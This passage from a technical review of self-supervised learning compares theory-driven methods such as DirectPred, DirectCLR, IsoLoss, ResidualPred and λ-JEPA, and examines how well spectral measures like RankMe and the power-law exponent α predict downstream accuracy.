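In the original experiments, DirectPred matched the default two-layer predictor and beat a trained linear predictor by 2.5 points after 300 epochs. Later experiments did not reproduce this advantage. Wang and colleagues' trained linear predictor came within 1.3 points of the original 300-epoch result in a third of the time, which suggests that much of the gap came from how well each team had trained the baseline.

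On STL-10, the predictors set by formula kept a clear lead. After 500 epochs, DirectCopy reached 83.0%, DirectPred 78.9% and the trained linear predictor 75.3%. On CIFAR-10, all three were between 89.3% and 89.6%.

In Wang and colleagues' linear model, a weight $w$ on a direction that augmentation leaves unchanged stops changing when $w^2+\epsilon$ equals $(1\pm\sqrt{1-4\eta})/2$, where $\eta$ is the weight decay. At $\eta=0.2$, a weight must start above $\sqrt{0.276-\epsilon}$ to avoid decaying to zero, and it then settles at $\sqrt{0.724-\epsilon}$. A small $\epsilon$ therefore preserves some weights that would otherwise start too low, but an $\epsilon$ above 0.724 drives every weight to zero.

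The experiments followed this pattern. On STL-10, accuracy after 100 epochs was 76.6% with $\epsilon=0$, 78.1% with $\epsilon=0.1$ and 31.1% with $\epsilon=1$. On CIFAR-10, the number of large eigenvalues in $F$ rose with $\epsilon$ up to 0.3 and then fell. These results are better evidence for the theory than the ImageNet scores, because they concern the spectrum and include a failure that the theory predicted.

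Another prediction held up less well. DirectPred uses the square root of $F$ and DirectCopy uses $F$ itself. In the linear model, a higher power of $F$ leaves larger weights on the surviving directions (0.72, 0.85 and 0.92 for powers of ½, 1 and 2 at $\eta=0.2$). Wang and colleagues expected larger weights to make the features easier to distinguish, but squaring $F$ did not help on STL-10, where the three powers gave accuracies of 77.8%, 82.0% and 80.9% after 300 epochs. The size of the weights may matter little because a linear classifier can rescale its inputs.

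### Contrastive training without a projector

Jing and colleagues applied their two-layer contrastive theory to the projector and inferred that a linear projector needs only to be diagonal and low-rank. In the theory, adjacent layers align, so any rotation inside the projector is redundant, and the projector ends up with low rank.

DirectCLR puts both ideas into practice by removing the projector and applying the contrastive loss to a fixed slice of the backbone representation's 2048 numbers. They compared it with several projectors, each trained for 100 epochs on ImageNet with a ResNet-50:

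| Projector | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None, loss on the whole representation | 51.5% |
| Linear, orthogonal | 52.2% |
| Linear, trainable and diagonal | 60.2% |
| Linear, trainable | 61.1% |
| Linear, fixed and low-rank | 62.3% |
| DirectCLR (fixed, low-rank and diagonal) | 62.7% |
| Two-layer nonlinear | 66.5% |

The diagonal projector came within a point of the full one, as the theory predicts. The orthogonal projector's failure is weaker evidence because any theory would predict it, since rotating vectors does not change the similarities between them.

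DirectCLR applies its loss to only a slice of the representation, but the rest can still learn useful features because the ResNet's last block adds its output to its input. Gradients from the slice pass back through the block's nonlinear layers to all the channels of its input, and the residual connection then copies that input into the whole representation. The last block therefore acts as a nonlinear projector. Jing and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that their theory does not fully explain why nonlinear projectors prevent collapse. DirectCLR thus depends on nonlinear layers and residual connections, which the linear model leaves out.

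The method has since been used mainly as a point of comparison. In a 2026 study of the projector, Manna and colleagues plotted the spectrum of the method's encoder alongside those of SimCLR and Barlow Twins.

### Equal growth rates with IsoLoss

The theory behind IsoLoss concerns speed. Halvagal and colleagues had found that each predictor eigenvalue multiplies the learning rate of its own mode, so weak modes learn slowly. For a squared-distance loss with views $z$ and $z'$, the gradient with respect to $z$ is $W_p(W_pz-z')$, and the leading $W_p$ is the multiplier. They removed it by moving the prediction inside the stop-gradient:

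$$L_{\text{iso}}=\tfrac12\,\lVert z-\mathrm{sg}(z'+z-W_pz)\rVert^2 .$$

This loss has the same value as the original, but its gradient is $W_pz-z'$. With a square-root predictor, the predictor eigenvalue follows $dp/dt=p(1-p)$ instead of $p^2(1-p)$. An eigenvalue that starts at 0.1 takes 4.4 units of time to reach 0.9 instead of 13, and one that starts at 0.01 takes 6.8 instead of 106.

Halvagal and colleagues derived a similar loss for cosine similarity and trained a ResNet-18 with it. The eigenvalues grew sooner than with DirectPred, and accuracy rose faster early in training. In the same experiments, the eigenvalues grew one by one under ordinary BYOL with a nonlinear predictor and cosine similarity. Simon and colleagues had not immediately seen this in their own BYOL runs, so stepwise learning with BYOL probably depends on the settings.

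| Method | Moving average | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | STL-10 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BYOL | yes | 92.6% | 70.5% | 91.7% | 38.3% |
| DirectPred | yes | 92.0% | 66.6% | 88.8% | 40.1% |
| IsoLoss | yes | 91.5% | 69.0% | 89.0% | 44.8% |
| SimSiam | no | 90.7% | 66.3% | 87.5% | 39.8% |
| DirectPred | no | 12.1% | 1.6% | 10.4% | 1.3% |
| IsoLoss | no | 91.5% | 64.3% | 87.4% | 40.4% |

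The final scores are mixed, and BYOL is still ahead on three of the four datasets. The runs without a moving average are more informative. In those runs, DirectPred fell to near chance, while IsoLoss kept most of its accuracy. Halvagal and colleagues had expected this, because theorists think the moving average helps by amplifying small eigenvalues, which IsoLoss also does. But they also found that IsoLoss recruited notably fewer small eigenvalues without the moving average and still lost little accuracy, which complicates the explanation.

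DirectPred, DirectCopy, DirectCLR and IsoLoss have not become standard methods. Demirel and colleagues' 2026 ImageNet tables, for example, include none of them.

### What a better score can show

Suppose a method built on a correct theory beats its baseline 80% of the time, and one built on a wrong theory still does so 50% of the time because researchers tune their own methods more carefully than the baselines. A win then raises confidence in the theory only from 50% to 62%. If researchers publish only the wins, readers learn even less from each one.

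Tian and colleagues predicted that a symmetric linear predictor would fail without a moving average, and that applying weight decay only to the predictor would fix this. The predictor then grows more slowly than the encoder, which makes their condition for alignment easier to meet. Without a moving average, the symmetric linear predictor reached only 36.6% accuracy on STL-10. Weight decay on the predictor alone raised accuracy to 71.1%, compared with 43.0% with no weight decay anywhere.

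The same condition is also easier to meet when the predictor's learning rate is higher than the encoder's, and raising it rescued training on STL-10 and CIFAR-10. It is hard to think of another theory that would have suggested both fixes.

They also tested whether modes get stuck at zero by subtracting a constant from every $s_j$ before taking the square root and setting negative results to zero. The encoder's gradient along a mode has the predictor eigenvalue as a factor, so a mode cannot grow when that eigenvalue is zero. When they recomputed the predictor at every batch, accuracy was very poor if they subtracted a positive constant, but adding a small one did little harm. When they alternated gradient steps with the formula, accuracy was about 75% even with the positive constant subtracted.

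These experiments support the theory's account of which modes survive, but they do not test which image features the modes represent. They also do not show that a trained predictor ends up at the formula's solution, because DirectPred could work well even if ordinary BYOL worked differently.

### Escape from collapse and ResidualPred

De Melo Costa and colleagues tested their JEPA theory on a quantity they could compute before training, the ratio $\mu$ of a mode's drive to its decay. In the linearised equations, a mode escapes collapse if $\mu$ is above 1. They trained JEPAs with linear encoders on three tabular datasets (aloi, helena and jannis) in more than 800 configurations, varying the scale of the predictor's starting weights and the context ratio, which is the share of input features that the encoder sees.

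Doubling the predictor's scale should halve $\mu$. At context ratios up to 0.4, the measured values of $\mu$ followed this rule closely over more than a tenfold range of scales, but at higher ratios they fell below it. Accuracy dropped sharply near the predicted boundary. At high context ratios, moving from a small predictor to a large one lowered normalised accuracy from 0.87 to 0.59.

The number of modes that the theory predicts will escape also correlated with the effective rank at the end of training. The correlation was 0.91 on helena and on aloi, and 0.62 on jannis, where several leading data directions have nearly the same variance, so small violations of the assumptions mix them. This is a stronger test than a gain in accuracy because the count comes from the starting conditions and predicts a property of the final spectrum. However, part of the correlation may reflect the harm done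 by large predictors, which other theories could also explain.

The agreement is weaker for T-JEPA, a published JEPA for tabular data with a nonlinear encoder. With a small predictor and a low context ratio, the quartiles of $\mu$ started at 0.09, 0.21 and 0.55, and the effective rank ended at 17. With a medium predictor and a high context ratio, all three quartiles started higher (0.22, 0.49 and 1.44), but the effective rank ended at 5. The theory requires only a few modes with $\mu$ above 1, so the quartiles are not a conclusive test, but the effective ranks are in the opposite order to the one expected from $\mu$.

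The theory implies that the predictor should not start with large weights. ResidualPred does this by starting the predictor close to the identity, so that $\mu$ depends only on the data and the masking. In a transformer, attention initially averages over all the tokens (the pieces of the model's input), which is far from the identity. ResidualPred therefore adds a constant such as 10 to each token's attention score for itself. With 196 tokens and otherwise equal scores, this raises the token's attention weight on itself from 0.005 to 0.99. The predictor can then learn to move away from the identity.

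| Dataset | Standard predictor | ResidualPred |
|---|---|---|
| jannis, settings with $\mu<1$ | 43.4% | 46.9% |
| helena, settings with $\mu<1$ | 8.6% | 21.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 64.6% | 68.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 36.8% | 40.9% |
| STL-10 | 71.3% | 75.3% |
| ImageNet-100 | 37.1% | 42.7% |
| ImageNet, 30 epochs | 25.2% | 31.7% |

The gains are consistent, but De Melo Costa and colleagues found that the theory's starting quantity did not explain them on images. At initialization, their estimate did not distinguish ResidualPred from the standard predictor. The drive was higher for ResidualPred in all nine matched comparisons, but only after they had trained the predictor alone for a few steps.

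Another of their controls is harder to fit to the theory. The linearised analysis treats the predictor as fixed, so the image experiment closest to its assumptions is one with a frozen predictor. But when they froze ResidualPred at its starting values, the representation collapsed and the entire gain disappeared. The benefit therefore probably comes from what the predictor learns after starting near the identity.

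Effective rank did not always predict accuracy either. In the 30-epoch ImageNet runs, I-JEPA with the SIGReg penalty reached an effective rank of 186 and an accuracy of 29.2%, while ResidualPred reached a rank of 189 and an accuracy of 31.7%. De Melo Costa and colleagues describe a high rank on images as necessary but not sufficient for accuracy. ResidualPred's advantage shrank when they trained for 90 epochs, and they did not test the full I-JEPA recipe.

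### A regulariser from the balance between layers

Demirel and colleagues built a regulariser on their result that a supervised linear network, $\hat y=W_2W_1x$, keeps its starting balance between the layers, $\Delta=W_2^\top W_2-W_1W_1^\top$. To see why, let $G$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the product $W_2W_1$. Gradient flow then gives

$$\frac{dW_1}{dt}=-W_2^\top G,\qquad \frac{dW_2}{dt}=-GW_1^\top .$$

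Both $W_1W_1^\top$ and $W_2^\top W_2$ therefore change at the same rate, $-(W_2^\top GW_1^\top+W_1G^\top W_2)$, so $\Delta$ stays constant. If $\Delta$ starts at $-cI$ with $c>0$, then $W_1W_1^\top=W_2^\top W_2+cI$ throughout training, which keeps the encoder $W_1$ from collapsing. $\Delta$ stays constant for any loss that depends only on the product of the two matrices, so the result does not require labels.

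This protection depends on the starting weights, which are hard to arrange in a deep nonlinear network. Demirel and colleagues therefore looked for a penalty that would produce the balance during training, and arrived at

$$\frac{\eta}{2}\left(\lVert W_1\rVert^2+\lVert W_2\rVert^2\right)-\frac{\nu}{2}\log\det\left(W_1W_1^\top\right).$$

Weight decay shrinks both matrices, and the logarithm pushes the encoder's small singular values up. The terms from the original loss still cancel, leaving

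$$\frac{d\Delta}{dt}=-2\eta\Delta-2\nu I .$$

If the encoder starts with full row rank, $\Delta$ converges to $-(\nu/\eta)I$. With $\eta=0.04$ and $\nu=0.01$, this limit is $-0.25I$, so the encoder's singular values eventually stay above about 0.5. The distance from the limit halves every 8.7 units of time.

For nonlinear networks, a penalty called SACReg applies the same idea to the covariance matrix of the representation, averaged over the views of each image. Ignoring a small stabilising constant, SACReg adds $\frac12(v-1-\log v)$ for each covariance eigenvalue $v$, plus a term that keeps the mean near zero. The eigenvalue term is 0 for an eigenvalue of 1, 0.81 for 4 and 1.81 for 0.01. The full method, λ-JEPA, applies SACReg to both the backbone representation and the embedding, and also trains the views to agree.

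They compared it on ImageNet with LeJEPA, which uses SIGReg; VISReg, which regularises the variance and distribution of the embeddings; and DINO and its successor iBOT. All runs below used vision transformers trained for 100 epochs. "Transfer" is the average accuracy of linear classifiers on eight other image datasets.

| Method | Small model, ImageNet | Small model, transfer | Base model, ImageNet | Base model, transfer |
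|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeJEPA | 62.5% | 68.7% | 69.7% | 74.2% |
| VISReg | – | – | 70.3% | 76.4% |
| DINO | 70.0% | 75.7% | 73.9% | 78.3% |
| iBOT | 70.9% | 75.9% | 77.0% | 80.7% |
| λ-JEPA | 69.7% | 77.6% | 74.2% | 80.9% |

λ-JEPA is well ahead of LeJEPA and VISReg, and at this training length it has the best transfer scores. After 400 epochs, the base model reached 76.0% on ImageNet and 82.0% on transfer, behind iBOT at 78.5% and 83.2%.

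On video, the clearest gain was on Something-Something-v2, a dataset of short clips in which the order of events matters. After 240 epochs the base model reached 43.9%, against 30.4% for LeVJEPA, the video version of LeJEPA. After 1,085 epochs it still led by 48.3% to 40.4%, but LeVJEPA was ahead on ImageNet by 61.0% to 57.1%. On the action dataset Kinetics-400, λ-JEPA scored 45.7% and LeVJEPA 44.6%, but λ-JEPA fell to 43.4% when it averaged its features over the clip, as LeVJEPA does.

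These scores do not test the balance argument, because SACReg would penalise small eigenvalues whether or not the balance between layers mattered. The theory's more distinctive advice is to protect the backbone representation as well as the embedding. To test this, Demirel and colleagues added only the backbone term to LeJEPA, VICReg, VISReg, SimCLR, DINO and BYOL on ImageNet-100, without changing the original losses. The backbone's effective rank and the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier rose substantially in all six. Linear classifiers also improved, though less for VICReg.

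The two views of an image generally became less similar in the backbone, so the gains did not come from greater invariance to augmentation. This is good evidence for regularising the backbone, but the experiment did not measure the balance between the layers of these networks.

### The optimiser and the order of learning

All the linear theories discussed so far assume gradient descent. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) shows how the order of learning changes under Muon, the optimiser DeepSeek used to train its V4 language model. Before each step, Muon sets all the nonzero singular values of a weight matrix's update to approximately 1 and approximately preserves its singular vectors. The paper's theory covers an idealised version that does this exactly and without momentum.

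In Saxe's supervised network, each mode has weights $a$ and $b$ and a target strength $s$. Under gradient flow, $a$ grows at a rate of $b(s-ab)$, so modes with larger $s$ speed up first. Idealised Muon keeps only the direction of the update, so both weights grow at rate 1 until $ab=s$. If the weights start near zero, $ab$ is about $t^2$ for every mode until the mode finishes at about $t=\sqrt s$.

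| Strength $s$ | Halfway time, gradient flow from $10^{-6}$ | Halfway time, idealised Muon |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 6.9 | 0.71 |
| 0.25 | 24.9 | 0.35 |

The two columns use different units of time, so only the order within each column matters. On the same data, Muon learns all the modes together and completes the weakest first. The order in Saxe's solution therefore depends on gradient descent as well as the data.

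A similar calculation for the linear Barlow Twins model gives a different order. If the weights start aligned with the eigenvectors of $\Gamma$, idealised Muon makes each singular value grow at rate 1 until it reaches $1/\sqrt{\gamma_j}$. During this growth the embedding eigenvalue is $\gamma_jt^2$, which reaches 1 at times 1, 1.4 and 3.2 for $\gamma$ values of 1, 0.5 and 0.1. The strongest mode still finishes first, because weak modes need larger weights in this model. But the weakest mode takes only about 3 times as long as the strongest, instead of 12. All the eigenvalues rise from the beginning, so the loss has no plateaus. The calculation does not cover random starting weights or deep networks.

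Dragutinović and colleagues also trained a nonlinear network with full Muon on images of handwritten digits, each with an added bright pixel whose position revealed the correct label. The network they trained with stochastic gradient descent relied more on the digit, while the Muon network relied more on the pixel. So the optimiser can change which features a network uses, at least in supervised training.

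Simon and colleagues proposed speeding up self-supervised training by changing the loss or the optimiser to concentrate the gradient on the small eigenvalues. IsoLoss comes close to this for methods with a predictor, and it sped up early training. Muon has a similar effect in linear networks. It is unclear whether anyone has built such a method for Barlow Twins, SimCLR or VICReg, the losses Simon and colleagues studied.

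Faster growth of the weak modes may also have a drawback. Dragutinović and colleagues trained a linear network with seven input encoders and seven output decoders, all sharing one hidden layer, to perform the same simple mapping from any input to any output. They trained it on only some of the pairings, using either stochastic gradient descent or idealised Muon. Both optimisers fitted these pairings perfectly, but only the network trained with stochastic gradient descent worked on the unseen ones. Its hidden layer had an approximate rank of 4, the true dimension of the task. The network trained with idealised Muon had memorised the pairings separately, and its hidden layer had a much higher effective rank.

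## The spectra of finished representations

Researchers can also test the solved models by passing images through finished networks and computing the eigenvalues. The linear Barlow Twins model predicts that the cross-correlation eigenvalues of the learned directions all equal 1 and the rest stay near zero. Researchers who measure finished encoders usually report a gradual decline instead.

The two results do not directly contradict each other. The theory describes embeddings, but most measurements are of the backbone representation, because model hubs usually publish only the backbone.

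### Power laws in trained encoders

A spectrum follows a power law if its $i$-th eigenvalue is proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$. Plotted with logarithmic axes, it is a straight line of slope $-\alpha$. A flat spectrum has $\alpha=0$. For a representation with 512 numbers and mean zero:

| $\alpha$ | Share of variance in the top ten directions | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 512 |
| 1 | 43% | 410 |
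| 2 | 94% | 117 |
| 3 | over 99% | 17 |

In *Investigating Power laws in Deep Representation Learning*, Ghosh, Mondal and colleagues (2022) found power-law spectra in the intermediate layers of three families of image network: VGG (an older convolutional design), ResNet and the vision transformer. The closer the exponent $\alpha$ was to 1, the better the features performed on later tasks.

In *α-ReQ*, the same group (Agrawal, Mondal and colleagues, 2022) turned this into a measure of quality that needs no labels. They expected the best $\alpha$ to be near 1 for two reasons. Neuroscientists had measured $\alpha\approx1$ in the visual cortex of mice and macaques, and Bartlett and colleagues had proved in 2020 that, with infinitely many features and a power-law spectrum, linear regression can fit noisy data exactly and still predict well only if $\alpha=1$, up to logarithmic factors.

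For finite networks, Agrawal and colleagues prove two bounds on linear regression trained by gradient descent. With $N$ examples, training time grows like $N^\alpha$, because the model learns slowest along the direction with the smallest eigenvalue. The bound on test error grows as $\alpha$ falls, because more of the variance lies in the tail. Together, the bounds favour an intermediate $\alpha$, but not 1 in particular.

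They then measured nine networks pretrained on ImageNet. Most intermediate layers had $\alpha$ below 1 in the convolutional networks and above 1 in the transformers, but the deepest layers of all nine had $\alpha$ close to 1. On STL-10, layers with $\alpha$ nearer to 1 gave higher accuracy. The paper reports the same correlation, −0.922, for layers with $\alpha$ above 1 and layers with $\alpha$ below 1. The negative sign makes sense in both groups if the correlation is between accuracy and the distance of $\alpha$ from 1, but the identical value may be a misprint.

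This evidence has two weaknesses. Both $\alpha$ and depth change from layer to layer, and accuracy rises with depth anyway in networks trained to recognise objects. Also, $\alpha$ approached 1 in the deep layers of a ResNet-50 whether the training used SimCLR, BYOL, Barlow Twins or labels, so we cannot use a value near 1 to decide which theory of self-supervised training is right.

A sweep over Barlow Twins settings avoids the first problem. Agrawal and colleagues varied the weight on the off-diagonal terms of the loss, the projector's width and the learning rate. They found that $\alpha$ separated good models from bad ones on both CIFAR-10 and STL-10, while the final loss did not.

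They call a good $\alpha$ necessary but not sufficient. Shuffling the representations among the images would leave the spectrum unchanged, but a linear classifier would then find nothing useful.

### RankMe

Garrido and colleagues base their measure, RankMe, on the effective rank of the embeddings. A linear classifier cannot raise the rank of its input. If the embeddings have rank $R$ and the label matrix has a higher rank, the squared error is at least the sum of the label matrix's squared singular values after the $R$-th. Extra rank therefore helps up to the number of classes.

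RankMe compares the effective rank of a model's embeddings with the accuracy of linear classifiers trained on its backbone representation. It covers 110 ResNet-50 models, trained on ImageNet with SimCLR, VICReg, two variants of these losses, and DINO. Among models trained with the same method, accuracy generally rose with rank.

Some full-rank models performed poorly. On StanfordCars, a dataset of car photographs, the best VICReg model did not have the highest rank. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, all the models scored too similarly to show a trend. Garrido and colleagues describe high rank as necessary but not sufficient for good performance, and advise against comparing different methods by rank. Their correlations above 0.99 are between the effective ranks of the same models on different datasets, not between rank and accuracy.

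RankMe did work well for choosing hyperparameters without labels, where it usually avoided the large errors that $\alpha$ sometimes made. These are ImageNet accuracies of linear classifiers on the embeddings:

| Setting varied | Chosen with labels | Chosen by RankMe | Chosen by $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| VICReg learning rate | 59.7% | 59.7% | 36.2% |
| SimCLR temperature | 56.9% | 56.5% | 51.5% |
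| SimCLR weight decay | 57.1% | 57.1% | 49.0% |
| DINO teacher temperature | 54.6% | 53.3% | 53.3% |

On the other datasets, $\alpha$ did slightly better on average. Garrido and colleagues found that the embeddings do not follow a power law, so an exponent fitted to them means little. We would expect this from the solved models, whose spectra have a plateau followed by a drop.

### Low-rank backbones behind high-rank embeddings

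The choice between embedding and backbone matters more than these studies suggest. Demirel and colleagues measured the embeddings and backbone representations of networks trained with VICReg, LeJEPA and VISReg, whose losses explicitly discourage collapse. The embeddings had a high effective rank, but the backbone representations had a low one, especially with LeJEPA and VISReg. Different images also had similar backbone representations, with an average cosine similarity of 0.58 for LeJEPA.

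This gap is the reverse of the one Jing and colleagues found in SimCLR, where the embeddings collapsed and the backbone did not. We therefore can't reliably infer the backbone's rank from the embedding's unless we know the loss.

A linear projector could not produce high-rank embeddings from a low-rank backbone, but a nonlinear one can. Demirel and colleagues give an example with two numbers. Let the backbone output be $h=(X,0)$, where $X$ is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability. All the points lie on a line, and the covariance eigenvalues are 2/3 and 0. Now let the projector compute

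$$p(h)=(h_1,\;|h_1|).$$

The points move to (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), which form a triangle. The two outputs are uncorrelated, with variances of 2/3 and 2/9. Multiplying them by $\sqrt{3/2}$ and $\sqrt{9/2}$ gives both a variance of 1. VICReg's variance and covariance penalties are then zero, although the backbone uses only one direction.

Two ReLU units are enough to compute $|h_1|$, and a sufficiently flexible projector could turn 257 distinct points on a line into 256 uncorrelated outputs. A loss on the embeddings alone therefore can't guarantee that the backbone's representation has more than one dimension.

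In Demirel and colleagues' ImageNet-100 runs, LeJEPA's backbone had an effective rank of about 36, or 7% of its 512 dimensions. A power-law spectrum would need an $\alpha$ between 2 and 3 to produce this. The effective rank was measured with RankMe, which does not subtract the mean, so part of the low value could come from a large average vector that all images share. But when Demirel and colleagues also applied LeJEPA's regulariser, SIGReg, to the backbone, the similarity between different images fell to 0.01, which implies a mean near zero, and the effective rank rose only to 9%.

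The SIGReg control left the spectrum almost unchanged. Linear accuracy fell from 60.4% to 58.9% and nearest-neighbour accuracy from 52.4% to 48.1%, whereas the paper's own regulariser improved both. SIGReg probably had little effect on the spectrum because it checks random one-dimensional projections of the features. A random direction mixes all the eigenvectors, so the variance along it is close to the average eigenvalue even when the spectrum is steep.

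### Where a slope could come from

Several departures from the idealised Barlow Twins model would change its flat spectrum, and they produce different shapes. Suppose the cross-view eigenvalues of the data are $\gamma_j=1/j$ and the embedding has at least 100 outputs. The table gives the cross-correlation eigenvalues in four cases:

- training to the end;
- stopping when the 20th mode is halfway up, with every eigenvalue starting at 0.001;
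- training to the end with a weight decay of $\mu=0.05$;
- the hidden layer of a fully trained two-layer linear network, without weight decay.

| Mode $j$ | Trained fully | Stopped early | Weight decay | Hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| 30 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.004 | 0 | 0.10 |

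Only the last column follows a power law. The derivation assumes that each mode has weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ that start small and equal. Training ends when $\gamma w_1^2w_2^2=1$, so $w_1^2=\gamma^{-1/2}$, and the hidden eigenvalue is $\gamma w_1^2=\sqrt\gamma$. In a deeper linear network with equal weights in every layer, the backbone eigenvalue is $\gamma^q$, where $q$ is the projector's share of the layers. If the data have $\alpha=2$ and half the layers belong to the projector, the backbone has $\alpha=1$ while the embedding is flat. This gap is much smaller than the one Demirel and colleagues measured.

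Early stopping gives a spectrum with a plateau and then a fall. An exponent fitted to this spectrum depends on the range of modes chosen. Modes 1 to 10 give $\alpha=0$, and modes 20 to 100 give about 3. Simon and colleagues' runs with standard settings provide some support for early stopping, because many embedding eigenvalues were still small late in training. A direct test would be to train one network much longer and check whether the fall moves to later modes.

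Weight decay makes the eigenvalues decline steadily to zero. Wang and colleagues' deep-network experiments confirm the direction of this effect for predictors set by formula, but not the shape of the eigenvalue curve.

Limiting the embedding to $d$ outputs only adds a sharp drop in the spectrum after mode $d$, so it can't explain a slope. Agrawal and colleagues varied the projector's width, but they used the results to relate $\alpha$ to accuracy and did not test what causes the slope.

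The projector's effect on the backbone spectrum has the strongest experimental support. Jing and colleagues and Manna and colleagues both trained SimCLR with and without a projector, and the backbone spectrum changed substantially. These experiments do not test the $\gamma^q$ formula. We could test it by varying the number of projector layers and checking whether the backbone's exponent rises with $q$.

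Depth can also steepen the embedding spectrum. In Littwin and colleagues' JEPA model, a feature's embedding variance is $\lambda\rho^{2L-1}$ for $L$ encoder layers. If $\lambda$ and $\rho$ each decay only as $j^{-0.1}$, a five-layer encoder gives $\alpha=1$. Littwin and colleagues tested the order in which linear networks learn features, but did not test this exponent in trained JEPAs.

The relative size of the layers' initial weights matters as well as the number of layers. Demirel and colleagues trained a small ReLU network with 50 hidden units to imitate a fixed one. When the encoder weights started larger than the output weights, the hidden effective rank rose from 47% of the maximum to between 58% and 64%. The training was supervised, so the result supports the mechanism but doesn't show that it shapes self-supervised spectra.

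### A span without an order

Even a correct theory of which directions a network learns may not determine the spectrum. Many losses fix only the span of the outputs, which is the set of all their linear combinations. Multiplying the outputs by an invertible matrix preserves this span but can change the eigenvalues, for example from 1, 1 and 1 to 4, 1 and 0.25.

Varıcı, Tsai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Eigenfunction Extraction for Ordered Representation Learning* that common contrastive and non-contrastive objectives recover only the span of the top eigenfunctions of a kernel, not the individual eigenfunctions or their order. The kernel measures how much more often two views occur together than they would by chance.

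Varıcı and colleagues describe two ways to recover the order, assuming that no two eigenvalues are equal. In nesting, the first output must solve the one-dimensional problem, the first two outputs the two-dimensional problem, and so on. Each output is then a single eigenfunction, provided each new function is perpendicular to the earlier ones. The Rayleigh–Ritz method finds the right rotation within the learned span after training.

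In the three-mode Barlow Twins example, with equal noise along every direction, the final cross-correlation eigenvalues are all 1, so they don't show the order in which the modes were learned. The covariance eigenvalues are 1.05, 1.10 and 1.50, and ranking the modes by them, largest first, reverses that order. Rayleigh–Ritz recovers the correct order by dividing the shared variance by the total variance along each direction, which gives 0.95, 0.91 and 0.67.

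The agreement depends on the directions having equal noise. If the first direction had a noise variance of 1, its ratio would be 0.5, the lowest of the three, but the model would still learn it first. The order of the eigenfunctions in a finished network is therefore not necessarily the order in which the network learned them.

The order of the features matters for later tasks when the classifier has a penalty on its weights. Ridge regression with a penalty of 0.1 keeps 91% of the coefficient on any feature of variance 1, whether reliable or not. Varıcı and colleagues propose scaling each eigenfunction by the square root of its eigenvalue, so that features with eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1 keep 90% and 50% of their coefficients. On image datasets, they also used the eigenvalues to decide which features to drop when a shorter vector is enough.

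A linear classifier trained to its optimum without a penalty on its weights makes the same predictions for every invertible linear mixture of the outputs. Its accuracy can therefore depend on the span of the outputs, but not on how steeply the eigenvalues fall within that span. The shape of the spectrum can affect accuracy only if the classifier has such a penalty, is not fully trained, or uses distances, as a nearest-neighbour classifier does.

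### Whether rank and α still predict accuracy

*A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen, 2026) is the broadest recent test. It compares several label-free measures of the backbone representations of 260 vision models, 32 of them trained only by self-supervision, with the accuracy of a linear classifier fitted with a small ridge penalty. The table gives the rank correlations. "Dominance" here means the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the largest one, which is high when no single direction dominates.

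| Dataset | RankMe, all models | RankMe, self-supervised | RankMe ÷ dimension, self-supervised | Dominance, self-supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| ImageNet | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Food-101 | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.75 |
| Flowers-102 | 0.09 | −0.18 | 0.02 | 0.89 |
| Places-365 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| EuroSAT | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.37 |

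Among the self-supervised models, RankMe's correlation was statistically significant only on Places-365 and EuroSAT, while the dominance measure's was significant on all six datasets. With a nearest-neighbour classifier, RankMe's correlations across all models rose on every dataset, to between 0.31 and 0.56. This fits the argument that the shape of the spectrum matters more for a classifier that uses distances.

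RankMe tracked accuracy much better within a single family of architectures, where 23 of 24 correlations were significant and positive, but much of this agreement probably reflects model size. Larger models in a family often have both more outputs and higher accuracy. When RankMe was divided by the number of outputs, only one correlation was significantly positive and eight were significantly negative.

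The exponent $\alpha$ did worse at predicting accuracy. Across models with $\alpha$ below 1, accuracy on CIFAR-100, ImageNet and Places-365 fell as $\alpha$ rose towards 1, the opposite of what Agrawal and colleagues proposed. Arputharaj and colleagues also found the estimate of $\alpha$ unstable, because it changes with the range of eigenvalues used for the fit.

Many of the plotted spectra were nearly flat before dropping sharply. This resembles the two-level prediction, but logarithmic axes exaggerate the plateau. For example, the exponential decay $e^{-i/200}$ has no plateau, but it falls only from 1 to 0.61 over the first 100 eigenvalues, which fill two thirds of a logarithmic axis running from 1 to 1,000.

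Intrinsic dimension was the most consistent predictor of accuracy, with lower values predicting higher accuracy. It estimates how many numbers we need to describe a point's position among its near neighbours. A curved sheet can have a low intrinsic dimension and still extend in many linear directions, so this result is compatible with the benefit of an even spectrum in self-supervised models.

These studies compare different models, whereas Kakati (2026), in *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, followed small LeJEPA encoders during training. The synthetic training images had three known factors, two for shape and one for energy, and the two views of each image shared all three. At every checkpoint, Kakati measured how well a linear readout could recover the factors.

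In nine of ten runs the readout got better and then abruptly worse, while the loss kept falling and the effective rank of the backbone rose. In every run that declined, the checkpoint with the highest RankMe came at or after the start of the decline. Its $R^2$, the share of variance the readout explains, was a median of 0.21 below the best checkpoint's, so choosing it was no better than taking the last checkpoint. Choosing by $\alpha$ lost little $R^2$ in these runs but picked checkpoints too early in runs that did not decline.

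The rise in rank remained in 11 of 13 declining runs after Kakati subtracted the mean, so the mean does not explain it. The effective rank of the embeddings stayed near its maximum throughout, so the original version of RankMe would not have revealed the problem either.

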